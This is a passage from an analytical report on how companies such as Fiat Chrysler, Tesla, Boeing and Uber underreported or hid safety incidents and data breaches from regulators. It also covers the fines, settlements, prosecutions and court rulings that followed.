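NHTSA noticed a discrepancy in Fiat Chrysler's early-warning data in July 2015, and the company admitted in September that its reports were incomplete, according to Automotive Fleet's *FCA Fined $70M for Regulatory Reporting Lapses* (2015). The causes were similar to Honda's. Fiat Chrysler's software did not detect when reportable information had arrived or changed, and the company had not updated the system to include its new brands. In NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015), Fiat Chrysler admitted that the failures were significant and dated back to 2003.

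Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay $70 million that December, before anyone knew how many reports were missing. An outside audit was still under way, and the settlement required the company to publish the findings. Like Honda, it had to file the missing reports and was released from further civil fines for past reporting failures. Together with a July settlement over its handling of recalls, the payment brought its penalties for the year to $175 million.

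The July settlement had already placed Fiat Chrysler under an independent monitor, the former transport secretary Rodney Slater, and the December deal added early-warning reports to his work. NHTSA extended its oversight in July 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that, according to the company, the extension was meant to "facilitate continued communication" and was not based on the company's performance. FCA US's *Industry “Best Practices” for the Management of Vehicle Safety* (2016) had also come out by then, and an outside consultant had assessed the company's reporting procedures for it.

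Fiat Chrysler's case suggests that a large fine may not prompt other companies to check their own reports. The government announced Honda's penalty in January 2015 and the causes were public, so any carmaker could have compared its claims files with its reports. Fiat Chrysler admitted its failures eight months later, and only after NHTSA had raised the matter. Over 14 months the agency also penalised Ferrari, the motorcycle maker Triumph and two makers of specialist vehicles, Forest River and Spartan Motors. These cases suggest that underreporting was common, although NHTSA may also have been looking harder after the Honda case.

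### Whether reporting improved

It is hard to tell whether reporting improved by comparing the number of reports before and after the fines. Honda began to include oral claims, so its numbers could rise even if it had become no more diligent about written ones. Honda and Fiat Chrysler also both added years of missing incidents to the database, and Fiat Chrysler settled before anyone had established how many it had missed.

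The best evidence that Honda's reporting changed comes from Klein's audit, and the change happened before the fine. After the March 2012 instruction to Honda's staff, the faulty codes accounted for nearly all the missing claims in his sample of 396. The date problem had mostly disappeared, and he called the new policy "largely effective". NHTSA had prompted the policy with a few phone calls, but those calls did not lead Honda to find the faulty codes or report the old incidents. That took an audit and a formal inquiry, at a time when the Takata recalls had brought Honda under much closer scrutiny.

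More reports help only if the agency uses them. Fox Business mentioned a government audit suggesting that NHTSA's safety investigators made little use of early-warning data. Safety Research & Strategies' *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine* argued that long-standing problems with the system mattered more than the penalty. If the agency rarely uses a database, a company is unlikely to be caught leaving things out of it. NHTSA found the gap in Honda's reports because it happened to have a second list.

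### The Standing General Order

In June 2021, NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires faster reporting than the early-warning system. It sets different rules for automated cars, such as robotaxis, and for driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. A crash involving either type of system can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

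NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle has to be towed. Companies must report most less serious crashes of automated cars by the middle of the following month, but they don't have to report minor driver-assistance crashes.

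| | Early-warning reports | Standing General Order |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Deaths and injuries blamed on a possible defect | Crashes with automation in recent use |
| What counts as notice | Written documents | Information in any form, from any source |
| Deadline | 60 days after each quarter | Five days for serious crashes |
| Maximum fine for a related series | $35 million (2015) | About $139 million (2025) |

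The order's definition of notice would have covered both kinds of incident that Honda excluded. A phone call, news story or lawsuit starts the reporting period, even if the company has not verified the claim. A company that lacks some details must file what it has and update the report later.

The amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the order. It ended the one-day deadline that had applied to Cruise, and companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the changes significantly eased some obligations. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new version did little about underreporting. Trends are also harder to measure now, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could simply reflect the higher threshold.

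NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The company must send NHTSA the full report, mark the specific words it wants withheld from the public, and justify the request.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry in August into Tesla crash reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla filed many of the late reports in one batch and others gradually. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which the company said it had fixed.

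NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), first sent on 25 September, listed 123 reports that the agency suspected were late. NHTSA asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash, and whether faulty communication modules in the cars had delayed the data. For some reports, Tesla had given the source of its information as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what this meant and when the first employee had been told. The deadline runs from the day Tesla received notice, so if a fault stopped crash data from reaching the company, a report filed months after the crash might still have been on time.

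In the September letter, NHTSA also raised more serious allegations it had received, that Tesla knew about some crashes from customers' claims and had not reported them at all. It asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data did not support, and why it had not reported one particular crash that killed four people. The revised questions are easier to answer but less likely to reveal unreported crashes, most of which NHTSA would have to find itself.

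Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. The inquiry was still open in October 2026, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, and NHTSA had announced no penalty. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day. If all 123 reports broke the rules, the fines would reach the $139 million ceiling once the reports were 41 days late. NHTSA rarely needs a fine that large to settle a case. Cruise, for example, paid $1.5 million for two incomplete reports under the same order.

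### Tesla's redacted crash descriptions

Tesla has also withheld crash details from the public. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and for most of the following year it asked NHTSA to keep every description of a robotaxi crash confidential, while other operators published detailed accounts. In May 2026 Tesla refiled its reports without the redactions, as described in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

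Most of the 17 crashes were minor, and many were not Tesla's fault. In six, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote operator took control of a car that had stopped making progress and drove it into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. People who saw only the crash count could not have known about the remote operators or the crashes that other drivers had caused. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that had often criticised the redactions, concluded that Tesla had harmed its own reputation by hiding information that was mostly in its favour.

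It is unclear what prompted the change, and Tesla did not extend it to its two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which both require the driver to pay attention. By Electrek's count, Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and redacted the description in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla drivers probably drive more miles using driver assistance than drivers of any other make, so the high total does not by itself show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous.

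Tesla argues that publication would help its competitors. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight crashes, which NHTSA had requested that March. Tesla wrote that releasing the data would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars collect and how it investigates crashes. This may be true of detailed technical data, but it is harder to accept for almost every short description of a crash when other large carmakers publish theirs.

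Electrek has tried to work around the redactions by matching the remaining details, such as the town, time and car model, with local news stories. By mid-October 2026 it had identified nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, a motorcyclist died after a collision with what local outlets called "a sedan". Tesla's report listed the car as a Model X with driver assistance engaged. The system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so the report does not prove that it caused this one. Readers would need the withheld descriptions to begin to judge the cause.

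### The Benavides verdict

Crash victims can sometimes use a lawsuit to obtain information that a company has not published. In April 2019, two years before the Standing General Order, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They said the car had sent Tesla video and sensor data within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. For years Tesla said it did not have the data. A specialist for the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it on purpose.

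In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. It argued that the driver alone was to blame, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

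The jury found that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn its users properly. It awarded no separate amount for the missing data, so the $243 million was not specifically a penalty for withholding data. But the recovered files helped the plaintiffs show what the car had detected before the crash, and the dispute over them gave jurors another reason to distrust Tesla. If the award stands, Tesla will pay over $100 million more for this one crash than NHTSA could fine it for all 123 late reports.

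## Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX flight control software

Boeing's most serious omission came before any accident. The company has admitted that two of its pilots withheld facts about a new automated flight control from US aviation officials in 2016 and 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After each crash, Boeing made public statements that the SEC later called misleading. Boeing has agreed to pay or spend about $3.7 billion under two settlements with prosecutors, but no US court has convicted the company or any of its staff over the MAX.

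### What MCAS did and who knew

The 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an older Boeing airliner. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and its nose pitched up in one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed. Airline pilots would not normally fly that manoeuvre, but the plane might have failed certification without a fix. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail.

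MCAS could originally act only in that manoeuvre, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to about 20%, so MCAS could act at nearly any speed the plane flew, including just after takeoff, when a plane has little height to recover in.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021, Boeing admitted that it had told only one of the two Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) groups assessing the plane about the software's wider operating range. That group judged whether the plane was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need and what their manuals had to cover. Boeing had briefed this group on the original design in June 2015 but did not tell it about the change.

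The training decision was worth a lot of money. Pilots could complete the lighter course in a few hours on a computer or tablet, while the heavier one required a full-flight simulator. Airlines that already flew the 737 would find the MAX more attractive if their pilots could skip the simulator, so Boeing made the lighter course a design goal. The FAA group provisionally agreed to the lighter course in August 2016, assuming the plane's systems would not change significantly.

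That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague, who replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them. The reply was fair at that point, but neither man then corrected the FAA group's understanding. A week later the chief pilot asked the group to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying the system operated outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA's July 2017 report required only the lighter course. Neither the report nor US airlines' manuals mentioned MCAS.

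As in the Cruise case, some officials knew a fact that others needed. But the two Boeing pilots knew which officials were unaware of it and had months to tell them.

### What Boeing said after the crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA's training group learned about MCAS's wider operating range only after the first crash. The second Boeing pilot, who had by then become chief technical pilot, told the group that he had not known about it either.

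A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release that its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved. According to the SEC (2022), the release picked out facts pointing to pilot error and poor maintenance from an Indonesian report, and assured the public that the plane was safe. It did not mention that an internal review had already found MCAS to be an ongoing safety issue, or that engineers were redesigning it. About six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on that claim.

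In the Macquarie case, the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, and Boeing's press release was closer to a half-truth. The SEC would have had a harder case if Boeing had said nothing about the cause of the crash.

### The grounding and the 2021 agreement

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and cleared it to return to service 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, according to Courthouse News. Boeing ousted Muilenburg in December 2019, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $200 million over misleading info on 737 MAX* (2022).

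On 7 January 2021, Boeing entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing later broke the terms and entered a second agreement in 2025.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1,770 million | None |
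| Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety work | No set amount | At least $455 million |
| Total | $2,513.6 million | $1,143.1 million |
| Fine as a share of the total | 9.7% | 21.3% |

The fine was less than a tenth of Boeing's $2.5 billion settlement in 2021. About 70% of the settlement was compensation to airlines for the grounding, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them toward this. Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* reported a $743.6 million charge to Boeing's accounts. That equals the fine plus the victims' fund, which suggests that Boeing had already accounted for the airlines' share.

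Michigan Public (2021) reported that an Assistant Attorney General accused Boeing's employees of choosing "profit over candor". Prosecutors fined Boeing only as much as it had gained, setting the fine at $243.6 million because that was Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain can deter a company by itself only if the misconduct is certain to be discovered. The sentencing guidelines allowed a fine up to twice as large, but prosecutors chose the minimum even though Boeing had not come forward voluntarily and had frustrated their investigation for its first six months.

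Prosecutors also decided against an independent monitor because they believed the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. They took into account that other Boeing staff had told the FAA's airworthiness officials about the wider range.

### The acquitted pilot and the SEC settlement

Prosecutors charged one person, the chief technical pilot who had written the simulator message, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. He mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for wider failures in Boeing's culture, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Uber's security chief, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of hiding a data breach, was much more senior than the pilot.

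Despite the acquittal, the FAA did not have the facts, as Boeing had already admitted. But the verdict made the prosecutors' account look weak. They had blamed the deception on two pilots and largely cleared senior management, then failed to persuade a jury to convict the more senior pilot. The lesson for staff at other companies was that withholding facts from a safety regulator might carry little personal risk.

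In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million to settle SEC charges of misleading investors. The SEC found that both had acted negligently, which neither admitted nor denied. Boeing's payment was over 80% of its 2021 fine for deceiving the FAA.

### The door-plug accident and Boeing's candour after 2021

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of the 2021 agreement ended, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. At the factory, Boeing's workers had removed the plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, and refitted it without the bolts that hold it in place. Prosecutors declared on 14 May that Boeing had breached the agreement.

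An attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) explains why. The explanation concerns factory records, and it neither accuses Boeing of deceiving the FAA a second time nor relies on the door plug. Boeing's mechanics and inspectors stamp each step of the work as complete, and the company relies on those stamps when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is airworthy. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping, and numerous reports that workers had broken its rules on removing parts, which require them to record each removal. It responded to the stamping reports with training but did not test well enough whether the training worked.

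In March 2024 the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, told senators that Boeing had not supplied records of the work on the door plug or the names of the crew responsible. Boeing then supplied the names but said it could find no record of the plug's removal. In June the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation because the company had given reporters unpublished details and its own view of the cause.

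Workers seem never to have created the missing record, so Boeing probably did not conceal it after the accident. Still, a company that does not record its work cannot give investigators a full account of it, however honest its managers are. By contrast, Boeing chose to brief the press, which was a strange decision for a company whose previous chief executive had paid a penalty for selective statements about a crash.

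Boeing improved in some ways. It appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020, set rules for formal communication with regulators and trained staff in transparency. In April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina, although by then they were deciding whether it had breached the agreement. Boeing seems to have fixed the kind of communication through which its pilots had misled the FAA, but neglected the factory records behind its other statements to the agency.

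### The rejected guilty plea

The breach allowed prosecutors to try Boeing on a charge whose facts it had already admitted, but they negotiated a guilty plea instead. Under the July 2024 deal, Boeing would have served three years' probation under an independent monitor and spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety. Its fine would have risen to $487.2 million, half of which it had already paid. The U.S. Department of Justice called this the maximum fine the law allows, which is twice the gain from the crime.

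Victims' families had asked for a far larger fine, of up to $25 billion, as Versprille (2024) reported in *Boeing 737 Max crash victims' families ask the Justice Department to fine*. The law also allows a fine of twice the loss that a crime causes, so a much larger penalty was possible if the deception had caused the crashes. Prosecutors said they lacked the evidence to argue that it had, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal*. District judge Reed O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the conspiracy had directly harmed the families, which gave them legal rights as crime victims, but prosecutors still calculated the fine from Boeing's gain.

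O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024. He objected that it marginalised the court in choosing and supervising the monitor, as quoted in OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024). He wrote far more about his other objection, which was to applying the Justice Department's diversity policy to the monitor's selection. Law professors quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn’t Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024) thought he had gone further than necessary. Families had opposed the deal as too lenient, but the next one was more lenient.

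### The 2025 dismissal

In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. Boeing again admitted the conspiracy but did not plead guilty. It agreed to hire a compliance consultant of its choice instead of accepting an independent monitor, and its directors had to meet the families. If Boeing breaks the terms within two years, prosecutors can charge it again.

The Justice Department argued that the agreement secured money and reforms immediately, while a trial was uncertain. It also pointed to improvements at Boeing and to the FAA inspectors now stationed full-time at the company's main factories. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report* (2025) states that the families of more than 110 victims supported the agreement, supported a settlement in general, or did not oppose the agreement. Some families wanted an end to proceedings that revived their grief.

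Other families wanted a trial. About 30 asked for a special prosecutor, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Catherine Berthet, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, called the decision "a denial of justice". These families argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that the fine was too low and that nobody independent would supervise the company. They also objected that prosecutors had already bound themselves not to prosecute when the judge had not yet ruled on dismissing the charge.

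Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed with much of this. He called the supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious", given Boeing's signed confession. Prosecutors had cited the pilot's acquittal as evidence of that risk, but O'Connor answered that the pilot had blamed Boeing's culture, which was consistent with the case against the company. He concluded that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He still dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, because the law let him refuse to do so only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or neglected the victims' rights.

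The families appealed. Prosecutors had negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting them, and in February 2020 the Justice Department had told a representative of the families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it. The court also found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly in 2025, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused a rehearing on 22 May, according to the case history in the U.S.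 Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

The 2021 agreement failed partly because prosecutors never carried out its main threat. Boeing broke the terms and still avoided a trial, a conviction and a monitor. It did pay a second fine and more compensation, but the two fines together came to only twice what it had saved on simulator training.

Civil suits against Boeing and its leaders have had mixed results. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). A Delaware court dismissed a shareholder suit against current and former Boeing directors and officers over the failings behind the door-plug accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Payments from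 the second victims' fund were about to begin in September 2026, according to Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026). Each victim's estate will receive an equal share of about $1.3 million.

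## Uber's hidden data breach and the conviction of its security chief

Prosecutors never charged Uber, but in October 2022 a federal jury convicted its former chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a felony. He had kept a 2016 data breach from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was already investigating an earlier one. In the Boeing case, by contrast, prosecutors charged the company and failed to convict its pilot. Sullivan's lawyers later argued that the government had never before prosecuted an individual for how a company handled a cyber incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025).

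### The first breach and the FTC's questions

In 2014 an outsider found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code that an Uber employee had accidentally made public on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The key gave access to an unencrypted file with the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers. Uber investigated, then told the drivers, state attorneys general and the FTC. The FTC began examining the company's data security soon after the breach became public.

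In May 2015 the FTC sent Uber a written demand for details of "any Breach or suspected breach" from January 2014 until Uber had fully complied, so it also applied to breaches that had not happened yet. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 agreement with Uber reproduces the demand. Sullivan's lawyers never disputed that it required Uber to tell the FTC about the second breach.

Sullivan had prosecuted computer crime for the government before moving to the private sector. He joined Uber as security chief in April 2015 and also became deputy general counsel in August 2016. He gave the FTC a presentation on Uber's security and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency. On 4 November 2016 he testified under oath about how Uber stored its access keys and encrypted its backups.

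### How Uber hid the second breach

Ten days after he testified, Sullivan received an email from someone who claimed to have copied Uber's database. The hackers had used stolen passwords to enter Uber's private GitHub account, where they found another cloud storage key in the code. Within about a day, the security team knew the hackers had taken some 600,000 drivers' licence numbers.

The hackers took records on about 57 million riders and drivers worldwide. Fortune (2018) reported the FTC's U.S. figures, which included 25.6 million names with email addresses and 22.1 million names with mobile numbers.

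Uber handled the technical response well, shutting the hackers out within hours, resetting passwords and replacing the keys. The rest of this account comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which reprints the rulings in Sullivan's case. In a shared log, one person noted that Sullivan "was just deposed on this specific topic". Another comment, which a witness attributed to Sullivan, was that the breach might "play very badly based on previous assertions". Sullivan told a deputy, "This can't get out."

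Uber had a bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws. Sullivan asked Craig Clark, a lawyer on his team, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark theorised that Uber could treat the hackers as its employees or agents to avoid having to disclose the breach. The programme usually paid at most $10,000, but the hackers demanded a six-figure sum and Uber paid them $100,000.

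In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements stating that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that he told Sullivan this was inaccurate, and that Sullivan said the wording would stay. The agreements also barred the hackers from telling anyone about the flaw or their dealings with Uber without the company's written permission. The hackers first signed under false names, then signed again under their real names after Uber tracked them down.

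Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. He then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's private data in the cloud were encrypted, even though the breach had shown that some were not. The Benton Institute's *Uber Agrees to Expanded Settlement with FTC Related to Privacy, Security Claims* confirms that the FTC announced a settlement with Uber in August 2017 without knowing about the second breach.

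Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that autumn. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said nobody had downloaded any data, and left out the scale of the breach and the size of the payment. He also lied to the outside lawyers Uber had hired to investigate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach in November 2017, about a year after Uber discovered it.

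### What the company paid

The largest penalty came from the states. On 26 September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to all 50 states and the District of Columbia, including $7.1 million to Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (2018). That is about $2.60 for each person whose records the hackers took, or $247 for each stolen licence number. The Alaska Attorney General's Office's *Alaska Attorney General announces $148 million settlement with Uber over data breach* (2018) describes the case as being about Uber's year-long delay in telling drivers. But the settlement also required Uber to adopt new security measures and undergo ten years of outside assessments, so some of the money was probably for weak security.

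The FTC withdrew its 2017 settlement and announced a stricter one in April 2018, which it finalised that October. Uber paid no fine under it, but must tell the FTC about any breach of consumers' data that a federal, state or local law requires it to report to a US government body. The FTC said Uber can face civil penalties if it fails to do so. Uber must also have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In a letter to commenters on the order, the FTC (2018) noted that the programme had to cover the handling of bug bounty reports, the channel Uber had used to hide the breach.

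European regulators fined Uber much less. In November 2018 the British authority fined it £385,000 and the Dutch authority €600,000, and France followed with €400,000 in December. The Dutch fine was for failing to report the breach on time, while the British and French fines were for poor security. The breach predated the EU's current privacy law, which allows far larger fines.

In July 2022 federal prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Uber, promising not to charge the company if it kept to the terms. Uber admitted what its staff had done and paid no criminal fine. Prosecutors said they were lenient because Uber's new management had investigated promptly and disclosed the breach voluntarily, and because the company had dismissed two of the people who led the response, rebuilt its legal and security teams, and already settled with the FTC and the states. They also required Uber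 to supply documents and help arrange witnesses for the case against Sullivan.

Kaplow and Shavell's model supports a much lower penalty for a company that reports something the authorities might never have found. The FTC had been close to finalising a settlement without learning of the breach, so Uber's new managers had a reasonable claim to a lower penalty. They also had little reason to protect their predecessors, which may be why Uber disclosed the breach when it did.

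The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of whether hiding the breach made financial sense. If the whole $148 million settlement was punishment for concealment and Uber had expected a 50% chance of discovery, reporting would have been cheaper as long as it cost less than $148 million. With a 20% chance, the limit would have been $37 million. Both limits would be lower if part of the settlement was for weak security. A 20% estimate would have been optimistic, because Uber depended on the silence of hackers who had just extorted money from it.

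### The two offences

A grand jury indicted Sullivan in September 2020. Prosecutors added three counts of wire fraud in December 2021 but dropped them before the trial. The jury therefore considered two offences, and to convict him of either it had to find every element proven beyond reasonable doubt.

| Offence | What prosecutors had to prove | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | A federal agency had a proceeding open | The FTC's inquiry into Uber |
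| Obstruction | Sullivan knew about it | He had testified in it ten days before the hackers' email |
| Obstruction | He intentionally and corruptly tried to influence, obstruct or impede it | The bug bounty plan, the false agreements and the $100,000 |
| Concealing a felony | Someone had committed a federal felony | One hacker's testimony and guilty plea |
| Concealing a felony | Sullivan knew what the hackers had done | The hackers' email and his team's findings |
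| Concealing a felony | He knew it was a federal felony | His years as a computer crime prosecutor |
| Concealing a felony | He did not notify federal authorities | Uber told them only in November 2017, under new management |
| Concealing a felony | He took an active step to hide it | The payment and the agreements |

"Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the law's definition expressly includes withholding or concealing information. The attempt does not have to succeed. Obstruction must be a substantial aim of the defendant, but it need not be the main one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison for obstruction and three for concealing a felony (misprision).

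Neither offence punishes a company or its staff for being hacked or for storing keys carelessly. Without the FTC's inquiry, the obstruction charge would have failed on its first element. If Sullivan had kept quiet without arranging the payment and the agreements, the charge of concealing a felony would probably have failed on its last element, which silence alone does not satisfy. State notification laws would still have applied to Uber, but breaking them would not have made Sullivan guilty of either crime.

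Uber had reported the 2014 breach, which had the same basic cause, and nobody faced charges over it. But that report led to a long investigation, and a second report would have shown the FTC that Uber had repeated its mistake and that its statements about encryption were wrong. The investigation therefore gave Uber more to lose by disclosing the new breach, while also increasing the risk to Sullivan if he concealed it.

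### The defence and the courts' answers

Sullivan's lawyers argued that the hackers' access became lawful once Uber accepted them into the bug bounty programme. If so, there was no felony to conceal, or at least Sullivan had reason to think so. The lawyers had some evidence for this, because Clark had advised the team that it could treat the incident as an authorised bug bounty if it secured the data, made sure it had not spread further and obtained a non-disclosure agreement. He believed Uber had met these conditions.

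The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the argument on 13 March 2025. It held that permission must exist at the time of access. If a company could grant permission afterwards, it could also withdraw it afterwards, which might make an honest researcher a criminal. Hackers could also steal data and demand retroactive immunity along with the ransom. The court added that an agreement meant to legalise the hack would have described it accurately. A year after the breach, Sullivan was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi.

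The defence also argued that Sullivan had only stayed silent and had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The trial judge, William Orrick, ruled that prosecutors did not need to prove such a duty, because a person who wilfully causes a company to break its own duty is also guilty. The appeals court reasoned that no jury could have convicted Sullivan for his own silence without also finding that he had caused Uber's silence. It therefore did not decide whether an employee can obstruct an agency by silence alone when neither the employee nor the company has a duty to speak, and the question remains unsettled in the Ninth Circuit.

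The defence's third argument was that Orrick should have told the jury to look for a link, or "nexus", between what Sullivan did and the FTC's inquiry. It said the payment and the agreements were meant to deal with the hackers. The Ninth Circuit answered that the standard elements already implied such a link when there was a single proceeding and the defendant knew about it.

The court amended its opinion on 12 November 2025 and refused a rehearing. Sullivan then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) to take the case, arguing that two other federal appeals courts require judges to instruct juries about the link. The Supreme Court declined without comment on 29 June (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). The conviction is therefore final, but a defendant in New York or Chicago might get a more favourable instruction than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

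### Whether Sullivan took the blame for others

Many security officers objected that Sullivan alone was blamed for a decision he shared with others. Clark devised the legal theory and helped draft the agreements, and Kalanick knew about the breach while he was chief executive. Prosecutors charged neither man, and Uber avoided prosecution partly by helping to convict Sullivan. Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, filed a brief in Sullivan's appeal.

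Prosecutors answered that Sullivan had deceived the people who could have corrected the problem. He kept the breach from the general counsel and from the lawyers handling the FTC's inquiry. During the settlement talks, he learned that the FTC was relying on false information from Uber, but he told neither the agency nor those lawyers. Orrick ruled in January 2023 that a jury could reasonably conclude that Sullivan, a former computer crime prosecutor, knew better than to rely on Clark's advice. Clark had also told Sullivan that a key sentence in the agreements was false, which makes it hard to argue that Sullivan simply trusted his lawyer.

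These answers are more convincing for Uber's lawyers than for Kalanick. Sullivan argued on appeal that he could not have caused Uber to stay silent, because he had told Kalanick, its chief executive, about the breach. The judges dismissed this in a footnote, saying that the argument did not cover everything he had withheld and had no legal support. That may be correct, but it does not explain why Kalanick had less responsibility for reporting a breach he knew about. The objection is stronger as a criticism of whom prosecutors chose to charge than as a defence of Sullivan, who would still have been guilty if Kalanick had also been tried.

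Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. On 4 May 2023 Orrick instead sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Orrick said he was lenient partly because the case was the first of its kind, and warned that later defendants should expect to go to prison. The probation was due to end in May 2026, a few weeks before the Supreme Court refused the appeal.

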